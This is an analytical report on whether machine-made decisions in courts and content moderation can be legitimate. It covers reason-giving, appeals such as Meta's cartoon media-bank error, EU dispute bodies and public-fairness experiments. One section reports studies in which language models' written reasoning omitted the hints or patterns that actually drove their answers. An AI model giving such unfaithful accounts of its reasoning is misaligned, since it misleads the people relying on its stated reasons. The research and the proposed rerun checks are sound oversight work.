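Few platforms could write a full explanation for every routine removal. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) suggests short, plain-language letters for decisions with significant consequences. Operators that cannot explain each decision can publish stable principles describing what the system is meant to do and what it will not do.

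### Whether the reasons must come from a person

Software can draft such a letter in seconds. The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that in a court this would not be enough. The abstract of De Oliveira's article *The AI Judge*, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. A court's authority to bind the parties depends on a justification that is specific to the case, that others can review, and that a human judge has written and can defend. Giving reasons is therefore part of judicial power itself, and more than a safeguard for transparency.
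2. Statistical systems cannot supply this justification, however accurate they are overall, because they produce correlations instead of reasons about the case.
3. Courts may therefore use software to support a decision but not to replace it. The test is whether reasoning by a human author remains the operative legal act.

The second step applies better to a risk score than to a language model. One of De Oliveira's examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a Wisconsin court had used a tool that predicts reoffending, and the tool's developer kept its method secret. That tool gave a score, whereas a language model can write an argument about this particular comment and friend. De Oliveira could reply that the text still comes from correlations and that nobody vouches for it. But the objection would then be that no person wrote the reasons, rather than that reasons are missing, so it would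 depend on the first step.

The test is also hard to apply from outside, because a judgment looks the same whether the judge worked out its reasons or read a draft and agreed with it. The argument is about courts, so it doesn't directly limit a platform, which has no judicial power to lose.

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, the law professor Cox (2026) challenges the related argument that people should judge because only people can properly explain their decisions. She first argues that someone who demands an explanation wants to know which considerations actually produced the decision (its operative reasons) and what justifies it, and wants the two to match. Cox calls this match "explanatory alignment". Without it, two people whose cases look the same on paper could get different results for an unstated reason.

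Critics say machines cannot provide this match. Cox leaves that question open but argues that human judges often cannot provide it either, even when they are honest and competent. The cause is normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do that would remain even with more facts.

In her example, an empty self-driving car is speeding towards a crowded intersection. Turner, a security researcher, hacks it and makes it swerve, which saves the crowd but injures a cyclist, Primo, who sues. The judge is evenly split between two theories. On the first, nobody may use another person's body as a mere means to save others, so Turner must pay. On the second, public necessity is a complete defence. Under each theory, the other's result is obviously wrong.

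Since the judge has no reason to prefer either option, flipping a coin is rational. Suppose the coin favours Turner. If the judge wrote that a coin had settled the matter, the ruling would be wrong under both theories, because on both, the case is not a toss-up. A rational judge therefore writes that necessity is a complete defence and leaves out the coin. Cox argues that the same problem often arises when the probabilities are unequal and the judge uses a more sophisticated method, such as weighing expected value.

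The example works only because disclosure is wrong under both theories. Cox considers the objection that a third theory might permit it, and replies that a judge cannot adjust their theories to fit every case. But an agency or a platform writes its own norms for giving reasons. If those norms require officials to say when a question was close and to give the best opposing argument, admitting doubt is no longer a mistake.

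Cox's argument also weakens De Oliveira's position less than it may seem to, because De Oliveira requires reasons that a judge has written and can defend, even if those reasons did not cause the decision. Primo can appeal against the ruling on necessity whether or not the judge flipped a coin before writing it.

Cox also does not conclude that machines should decide. Some scholars hold that people have a right only to the better decision, whoever makes it, and she objects that this assumes someone knows what "better" means. A designer who is unsure may build in the most probable moral theory, but the software then ignores how much is at stake under each theory. It can be better to follow a less probable theory when ignoring it risks a much greater wrong, provided that the two theories' stakes can be compared.

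Cox proposes asking how much to decide at once, which she calls the "scope of choice". For example, a person can adopt a weekly meal plan or order each meal separately. Most software is like the meal plan, because it settles thousands of cases in advance. That suits a self-driving car, which has no time to deliberate, but courts exist partly to decide hard cases as they arise. Cox does not claim to know the right scope for each setting. She allows that newer systems, which detect their own uncertainty and ask people questions, might work with a narrow scope.

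### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

Experiments give good reason to doubt a model's account of how it reached a decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions for models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. These rates may not hold for newer models.

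Human judges can also fail to mention what influenced their decisions. The federal judges in the war-crimes experiment responded to the defendant's character, but none of them mentioned it. However, an organisation can check whether a fact influenced a model by rerunning the case with only that fact changed, which isn't possible with a judge who remembers the case.

The last part of the statement, about what would have changed the result, makes such a test possible. The platform told the person who reported "my cholo" that it would have removed the comment if the friend had objected. To check this, the platform can add an objection to the thread and submit the case 20 times. If the comment stays up in 18 of the runs, the statement was false, and users who rely on it will misjudge what they may post. If the model removes the comment every time, the objection does affect its decision. The decision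 may also depend on something the statement left out, such as the writer's name, so the platform also has to vary facts that should make no difference.

### One cartoon and 215 appeals

Good reasons are of little use to people who cannot contest them. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes an appeal system that failed even though nearly everyone who appealed won.

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest that showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it because it matched an image in a "Media Matching Service bank". These banks store digital fingerprints of images that reviewers have judged to break the rules, so that software can find and remove copies. A reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank for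 criminal organisations, although two reviewers are supposed to agree before an image is added.

Of the 215 people who appealed against removals of the cartoon, 210 won. The user who took the case to the Board was apparently one of the five who lost. In that user's appeal, Meta dropped its original reason and upheld the removal under its violence and incitement policy instead. Meta later conceded that both decisions were wrong.

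Each successful appeal restored one copy, but the cartoon stayed in the bank, where it could trigger more removals. The successful appeals had set off an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the company had still not reviewed the entry. Meta corrected the bank and reversed the remaining removals and the penalties attached to them only after the Board chose the case.

The case helps to show that an appeal is more than a formality only if the person or panel hearing it is separate from the original decider. Most of Meta's appeal reviewers were willing to reject the bank's result, which they might not have been if they had added the cartoon themselves. Rerunning the same model would not provide this separation, because a consistent model would repeat its mistake and an inconsistent one would give a second result that depends mostly on chance. A reviewer who finds a new ground for the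 old result should also let the user answer it before the decision becomes final.

The appellant and the reviewer need access to everything the first decider relied on. In a case about a slur, that includes the thread, any translation and the version of the policy in force. In a case about a cartoon Meta had removed, the Oversight Board asked Meta 26 questions and got full answers to 24. One of the two partial answers concerned the error rates of Meta's media-matching banks. Meta also barred the Board from publishing how many copies of the cartoon had been removed.

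An appeal must be able to change the result and, preferably, correct the source of the mistake. Abiri asks for remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules". Meta's reviewers could reverse individual decisions, but nobody with the power to correct the bank acted on their findings.

An outside body should review an organisation's decisions, because the organisation may overlook its own failures or prefer not to correct them. Meta, for example, must follow its Oversight Board's decision on a post and assess whether it can apply the decision to identical posts in similar contexts. It must also respond to the Board's wider recommendations, but can reject them.

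### Out-of-court bodies in the EU

The DSA lets users in the EU challenge a moderation decision by complaining to the platform or going to a certified out-of-court dispute settlement body. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users had challenged through platform complaints.

One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. These are the results for cases in which the Centre could review the content:

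| What the platform had done | Decisions after review | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Left up content that a user wanted removed | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed a user's content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so the 59% is not an error rate for moderation in general. On hate speech, the Centre overturned 70% of decisions to leave a post up and 45% of decisions to remove one. Platforms evidently make both kinds of mistake, though the 45% comes from only 77 cases.

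The Centre made another 7,378 decisions, or 72% of the total, without seeing the content, because the platforms did not send it. In such cases, it rules for the user by default. Counting these rulings as reversals would raise the overall rate to 88%, but that rate would reflect missing records more than bad moderation. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act* reported earlier that the Centre had overturned more than three-quarters of 1,500 decisions, but that share also included cases in which the platform had provided nothing to review.

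A default win may change nothing, because the Centre's decisions do not bind the platforms. Platforms must engage with the process in good faith, but the Centre still lacks consistent data on whether they carry out its decisions. Suspended users suffer most from this. They brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes, and in the vast majority the platform did not provide the post that led to the suspension. Eder, Russo and colleagues also identify platforms' participation and information-sharing as limits on the system in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Some of them work for User Rights, another out-of-court body, so they have both experience of the system and a stake in it.

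Funding complicates the Centre's independence. The Centre began with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded. RTÉ (2025) reported that platforms would fund it in future by paying a fee for each case, while users paid nothing. A body funded this way takes money from the companies it judges but earns more when more users bring disputes, so it has some reason to please each side.

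The Centre checks whether a platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions based on human rights. Most disputes are about those policies rather than the law, because platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms in the first half of 2025. A user who thinks the policy was misapplied can therefore get a useful ruling from the Centre, but one who thinks the policy is wrong has to persuade the platform to change it.

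### What appeals can show about a norm

Organisations can use appeals to learn when a norm needs changing. After the cartoon case, Meta said more of its teams would adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, this feature pauses enforcement against a group of matching images after a small number of successful appeals, so that people can review the bank entry again. Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks in the form the Board wanted, because it thought the figures would give an incomplete picture.

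A circuit breaker can work with few appeals. Suppose it trips when at least nine of the first ten succeed. If 30% of appeals against correct entries succeed, it would wrongly trip for about one in 7,000 such entries. The 30% is the Commission's overall figure and is probably too high for correct entries. At the cartoon's 98% success rate, the breaker would trip 98% of the time. Meta could then have caught the mistake after ten appeals instead of 215. These calculations assume that reviewers decide each appeal independently.

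Other patterns call for other responses:

| Pattern in the appeals | Probable cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered reversals with nothing in common | Ordinary mistakes | Correct each case |
| Almost every appeal about one image or phrase succeeds | A wrong entry in a list or database | Delete the entry and restore every copy, whether or not its owner appealed |
| Reviewers split over similar cases | Unclear or contested wording | Clarify the norm, or have people with authority over it settle the question |
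| Reversals cluster in one place, and reviewers there agree | A local meaning | Make a local exception, within the floor of rights |
| Appeals fail, but users keep raising the same objection | A dispute about the norm itself | Reopen the norm |

An organisation that tracks only its reversal rate will miss the last pattern. If the slur policy had no exception for friends, reviewers would correctly reject every appeal about "my cholo", and the low reversal rate would look like a success. The organisation has to read failed appeals too. If it records the strongest opposing view in its statements of reasons, it can count how often the same view recurs.

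Reversal rates can differ between countries because users appeal different kinds of posts, so a difference does not by itself justify a local exception. Suppose that a platform removes every use of "cholo", and that on appeal, reviewers in every country reverse 90% of removals of friendly greetings and 10% of other removals. If greetings make up 85% of the appeals from Ecuador and 15% of those from Spain, the overall reversal rates are 78% and 22%. The platform might conclude that Ecuador needs its own rule, even though reviewers in both countries treat the word in the same way. It needs an exception for greetings in every country instead. Comparing reversal rates for similar posts across countries would reveal this.

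Whoever changes a norm also has to decide what to do about people who lost under the old one. A platform can easily restore their posts. If a benefits agency decides that its reading of "unfit for work" was too strict, it may owe claimants like the warehouse worker years of payments, which gives it a reason not to look for a pattern of mistaken refusals. Outside reporting can counter this reluctance. According to the European Commission, out-of-court bodies report to their national regulators every year, and each regulator publishes a report on their work, with recommendations, every two years. Two years is much too slow for correcting a wrong database entry, but it may be fast enough for resolving a dispute about a norm.

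Appeals also reveal nothing about people who do not appeal. Some do not know they can, cannot use the form in their language, or expect to lose. The removed cartoon in the Oversight Board's case had been viewed only three times, so nobody but its author was likely to complain. To find similar mistakes, an organisation has to review a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged.

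## When machine-decided outcomes are legitimate

Legitimacy is a decider's right to have its decisions accepted as binding, even by people who think a particular decision is wrong. Perceived legitimacy is whether people do accept them as binding. Even if an organisation explained every decision, heard every appeal and corrected its norms, someone who lost could still ask what gives it the right to decide.

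Legal authority and public acceptance can exist without each other. In 1954 the US Supreme Court had the authority to rule that states could not segregate their schools, but many white southerners refused to accept the ruling. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, was unlawful, yet many recipients paid, some presumably because they assumed that a government agency was entitled to the money.

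Performing well doesn't give a system the right to decide. Abiri distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely, from legitimacy, which concerns who may set those objectives. Social media, for example, made it much easier to speak and organise, but people still asked why a handful of companies should make the rules. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean what the public believes, which this report calls perceived legitimacy.

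### Five grounds for a right to decide

On a contested question, the right to decide has to come from something other than having the correct answer.

Consent is the simplest ground for legitimacy, and it applies well to the AAA's AI arbitrator, which is used only if both companies choose it. Consent means less when refusing is difficult. The philosopher David Hume compared people who supposedly consent to a government by staying in the country to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Platform users can leave more easily than that, but the warehouse worker has no alternative. Consent also binds only the people who gave it. The two friends in Ecuador might agree to let software judge "my cholo", but a stranger who reads the comment has not agreed to that.

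A democratic legislature can authorise a benefits agency to use software without each person's agreement, just as it authorises the agency to employ officials. But that authorisation may not cover every choice built into the software. If the statute's only test is "unfit for work", someone still has to decide how much pain meets it, and it is not obvious that legislators left that decision to a contractor's engineer. The agency could fix this by adopting the threshold through public rulemaking. An online platform has a harder problem because its users do not correspond to any electorate.

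A third ground for legitimacy is better outcomes. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate for people if following its directives would help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than using their own judgement would. This argument suits a tax calculator, but on a contested question nobody can show that the software's answers are better without taking a side. The argument still has some force where having a settled answer matters more than which answer it is. For example, one predictable rule on reclaimed slurs may serve users better than the shifting views of fifty moderators.

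A fair procedure can bind people who disagree about the result. A good procedure, including a hearing before software, must also base its decisions on reasons. Flipping a coin is fair, as the philosopher David Estlund pointed out, but few people would let a coin settle a disability claim.

The last ground is public reason. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. Applying this idea to single decisions goes further than Rawls did, and means that each decision should rest on reasons that people with different outlooks can accept as relevant. One religion's teaching about insults would fail this test. The reasons of both moderators in Quito would pass, since people on either side can recognise both free expression and protection from insult as relevant. Public reason can rule out some arguments,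 but it often does not settle which of the remaining ones should prevail.

These grounds have different weaknesses, so a decider can rely on several at once. The agency could combine a statute, publicly adopted criteria and a real appeal. The platform has only weak consent and whatever reasons and appeals it provides. That may be enough for running its own service, but it is a poor basis for deciding how a whole community may talk about itself.

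### The case against machine judges

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher John Tasioulas considers software that replaces appeal judges instead of assisting them. He sets aside mercy and democracy and looks only at the formal side of the rule of law, where software should do best. He uses Fuller's eight requirements: laws should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials should act in accordance with them. Software seems well suited to the last requirement, which Fuller called congruence, because it doesn't get tired or take bribes.

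Tasioulas replies that congruence also concerns how officials reach a decision. The rule of law matters mainly because it respects people's rational autonomy, meaning their ability to weigh reasons and act on the result. He borrows a comparison from Plato's *Laws*. The doctor who treats slaves prescribes by trial and error and explains nothing. The doctor who treats free citizens learns from his patients, explains the illness and gets their consent. Tasioulas thinks that a machine judge resembles the slaves' doctor in three ways:

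1. **It lacks explainability.** There may be no explanation of its decision, or only one that is too technical to follow. The explanation may also fail to justify the result. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the pictures, which explains its answers but is a bad reason for them. Finally, a good legal justification may have played no part in producing the decision.
2. **It lacks answerability.** A human judge commits herself to a ruling, and the losing party can hold her to it. The people who designed and adopted a system answer for it in general, but Tasioulas thinks this is less direct and personal than standing behind one decision.
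3. **It lacks reciprocity.** Citizens guide their conduct by the standards that officials will apply to them, and at a trial each treats the other as someone who can understand and act on reasons. Software cannot take part in this mutual recognition.

Language models weaken the first argument, as they do De Oliveira's, but not its last step, because the reasons a model gives may not be the real reasons for its decision. The argument from answerability is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on how good the technology is. One reply is that an official could adopt each machine decision as her own and answer for it. Another is that human answerability can already be weak. Staff who spend four minutes on a debt file are responsible for the result but may remember nothing about it. Tasioulas himself leaves open the extent to which better results could outweigh these values.

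On the standard view of adjudication, appeal judges in hard cases must exercise judgement because the law leaves them a choice. In *Algorithms and adjudication*, William Lucy (2023) argues that "technological evangelists", who hope that algorithms will make law certain, determinate and impartial, contradict both this view and its main rivals. The standard view is the default account of how adjudication works and why people value it, so anyone who rejects the view must also reject the practice. The evangelists therefore want to end adjudication as people know it rather than improve it.

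Lucy discusses a system that used patterns of words to predict the outcomes of European Court of Human Rights cases with 79% accuracy. Such a system predicts judgments rather than making them, so if it replaced the court, there would soon be no new judgments to predict.

The obvious reply to Lucy is that ending a practice can be an improvement, and a default view can be wrong. Defenders of machine judges can also accept that the law doesn't always have one answer and that hard cases take judgement. They can then argue that a language model's weighing of arguments is close enough to judgement, or they can leave hard cases to people. Lucy offers little argument against leaving hard cases to people, because his essay covers only hard cases.

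In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, the philosopher Janna van Grunsven (2026) draws on Iris Murdoch's work on moral perception to argue that AI adjudication disrupts law's ability to help people see morally important things they had overlooked. The worry is most plausible for software that learns from past judgments, since these record what earlier judges noticed. But software might also point out something that a busy judge has missed.

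### The case for machine judges

The American law professor Eugene Volokh would accept a machine judge if a panel of expert lawyers found its opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges. He holds that "what matters is the result, not the process" (quoted in Tasioulas). Supporters of machine judges expect better results mainly because human judges are inconsistent.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this inconsistency "noise". The same judge may decide differently on different days, some judges are harsher than others overall, and some are harsher only towards certain people. In one US study of asylum cases assigned at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. If their caseloads were similar, at least 83% of applicants would have had a different result before the other judge. Those two judges were the extremes, so most pairs would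 differ less.

Sunstein answers that an algorithm treats identical cases identically, regardless of the day. This is true of a fixed formula but not of every language model, as the repeated runs on split appeals showed. Software can also be consistently wrong. Tasioulas adds that a judge who departs from a rule for a good reason is not being noisy.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, reports that human judges struggle most with high-risk defendants, and that stricter judges do not concentrate on detaining the riskiest ones. But it describes a study in which a risk tool's recommendations wrongly predicted reoffending more often than judges working alone did, and would have imposed cash bail too harshly.

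Access to justice may be the better argument. Tasioulas cites OECD research which found that only 46% of the world's people live under the protection of the law, and he puts Brazil's backlog at 100 million cases. For someone who would otherwise wait years, the alternative to a machine judge is often no decision. Likewise, a patient in Plato's comparison who cannot get the citizens' doctor may still want the other one. Critics can reply that the poor would then get software while the rich kept human judges, and that governments would feel less pressure to pay for courts. A right to a human hearing on appeal would partly meet this objection, as would limiting the software to routine claims, which would still shorten the queue for contested ones.

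### How fair people think machine judges are

None of these arguments shows what the public would accept. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in the United States that tested this. Participants read about a man who always lost his case. In the first experiment, with 1,710 people, he was refused a refund for a camera, denied bail on a drugs charge or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision came from a person or an algorithm, and participants were told that both were highly competent. The cases also varied in whether he got a hearing and whether the reasoning followed a flowchart that anyone could check or was too complex to describe simply.

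Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7. Ratings were 0.47 points lower for the algorithm than for the person. A hearing added 0.30 points and an interpretable decision added 0.31.

The second experiment repeated the bail case with 5,086 people. These averages follow from the paper's regression estimates:

| Decision-maker | No hearing | Hearing | Not interpretable | Interpretable |
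|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 4.06 | 4.32 |

Human judges scored 0.58 points higher than algorithms overall. A hearing and an interpretable decision together added about as much, so an algorithm that offered both scored about the same as a human judge who offered neither. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call this "algorithmic offsetting". It works only if the algorithm gives people more process than the human judge does. When the algorithm and the human judge both offered a hearing, the human judge still scored clearly higher.

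The researchers also estimated how much different beliefs contributed to people's preference for the human judge. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective for 12%, and beliefs about whether John had a voice for 2%. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that the data cannot confirm. If they are roughly right, proving that the machine is accurate could eventually close much of the gap. But an agency can prove accuracy only where there are known correct answers, so this would help less with contested questions.

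The gap was 0.35 points for the refund decision, which depended on facts, and 0.56 points for the sentencing decision, which required moral balancing. The difference was not statistically significant, and Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found no evidence that people mind machine judges more in value-laden cases. However, their estimate is compatible with the gap being anywhere from 0.25 points smaller to 0.65 points larger for sentencing. The sentencing decision also involved far higher stakes, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of values.

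Giving people reasons for a decision can also improve how they rate automated decision-makers. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany about decisions on a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a university application. Some participants saw only the outcome, some read that it followed "the applicable regulations", and some saw the general criteria. Others read how the criteria applied to the person, or what would have changed the result. These individual reasons raised the ratings of both human and automated decision-makers, but they helped automated ones more and in some cases effectively closed the gap between the two. The researchers wrote the reasons themselves, so the result shows that well-written reasons can raise ratings whether or not they describe how the software decided.

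Adding a human reviewer can also close the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic judges, as *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* found on a smaller scale. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) compared a human judge, an algorithm, and a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation in a study of 7,651 people. Participants saw the reviewed decisions as being as fair as purely human ones, even when the review was minimal. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight leads people to accept a flawed algorithm.

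The reassurance was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, describes a related 2024 finding that racial and ethnic minorities in the United States approved of AI judges more than the majority did. Both findings would make sense if some people already distrust human judges, although neither study establishes this.

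### Differences between countries and kinds of dispute

The widest comparison between countries measured fear of AI rather than fairness. For *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) surveyed 500 people in each country about AI in six occupations. Participants rated how much each job needs eight traits, such as fairness and warmth, and how far AI could ever have them. People were more afraid when they saw a larger mismatch between the two. AI judges were the most feared of the six in almost all countries, according to heise online's *Significant differences in the fear of AI in professions*. Fear was higher in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States and lower in Turkey, Japan and China, according to a press release from the German science news service idw.

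People can have little fear of AI and still want humans to decide. For *Psychological Features of Dispute Content and Public Acceptance of AI*, Fujita and Watamura (2026) asked 1,384 people in Japan about 46 legal disputes. Participants strongly preferred human judges for disputes about personal relationships. They were more open to AI in disputes about institutions and procedures, but still preferred humans in most of these. A second sample of 596 people showed the same pattern. The divide between personal and institutional disputes does not quite match the one between value and fact. The warehouse worker's claim is institutional but includes a contested value question, while a quarrel between neighbours may depend only on who broke the fence.

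The software's role also affects legitimacy. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* reports that people in a nationally representative survey in Kenya considered an AI law clerk's influence on a case no less legitimate than a human clerk's. The AI clerk only advised, so this result is not evidence that people would consider a machine's decisions legitimate.

### What these surveys cannot show

Participants in these experiments had nothing at stake. They read about John Smith for a few minutes and then rated a procedure they had not been through. We cannot tell from their ratings whether a real defendant who spends an hour answering a machine's questions would feel heard or insulted. People who go to court also differ from a national sample, because many are poor and some have appeared in the same court before.

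Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia compared the algorithm with a skilled human judge, but for someone in a backlogged court the alternative may be a three-year wait. They collected their data in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot that could discuss their case. A gap of half a point also doesn't measure how many people would refuse to pay a fine. A court would have to test that by randomly assigning real, low-stakes cases to a judge or an algorithm, with the parties' consent, and then comparing appeals and compliance.

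Even a perfect study of this kind would measure only perceived legitimacy. If everyone in a country accepted a machine's rulings because the government had lied about how it worked, their acceptance would not give it a right to decide.

### Turning the grounds into checks

Abiri proposes three principles for regulators. Integration means that the important rules come from the sources people already expect public rules to come from, such as a legislature, an agency or a code that a regulator supervises. People should be able to ask for a change and get a response. Familiarity means publishing rules and reasons in forms that local people know and trust, with a log of changes. Contestation means an impartial review that can change the result.

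The second principle matters most across borders. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, argue that "transparency", "bias" and "fairness" mean very different things in common-law and Chinese courts. Two courts could therefore both report passing a transparency check after doing quite different things.

Abiri also distinguishes thin legality, which is the form of law, from thick legality, in which a political community makes the rules and can challenge them. Thin legality alone can win acceptance. He cites a study in which people in China saw policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate when they had a legal form, even without independent courts. Organisations can therefore gain deference by displaying policies, training and review boards that change little in practice, a risk Abiri calls legitimacy-washing.

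He expects such displays to backfire when people recognise them as theatre, but the experiment on minimal human review suggests that many people would not. A check therefore has to test whether a procedure has any effect, not just whether it exists. Similar checks are possible for authorisation and reasons, the other two grounds that Abiri's principles cover.

| Ground | What to check | Sign of an empty procedure |
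|---|---|---|
| Consent | Could people refuse at a reasonable cost, and did they know what the software would decide? | Refusing means losing the service |
| Democratic authorisation | Did a body that the affected people recognise adopt the value choices? | Consultations never change a draft |
| Better outcomes | Does the system beat the existing process where correct answers are known? | The accuracy figures cover only easy cases |
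| Fair procedure | Does an independent reviewer correct mistakes and their source? | Reviewers approve drafts with planted mistakes |
| Public reasons | Do the stated reasons predict what happens when the facts change? | The same letter would fit the opposite decision |

A platform judging the phrase "my cholo" could pass the last two checks on its own. Abiri doubts this is enough, because court-like procedures can justify how a company moderates speech but not its power to do so. To pass the second check, the platform would have to let a body that Ecuadorians recognise adopt the policy on slurs, perhaps through a code that a regulator supervises. That would give a government some influence over what people may say, so the code would need to guarantee basic rights that the regulator could not weaken.
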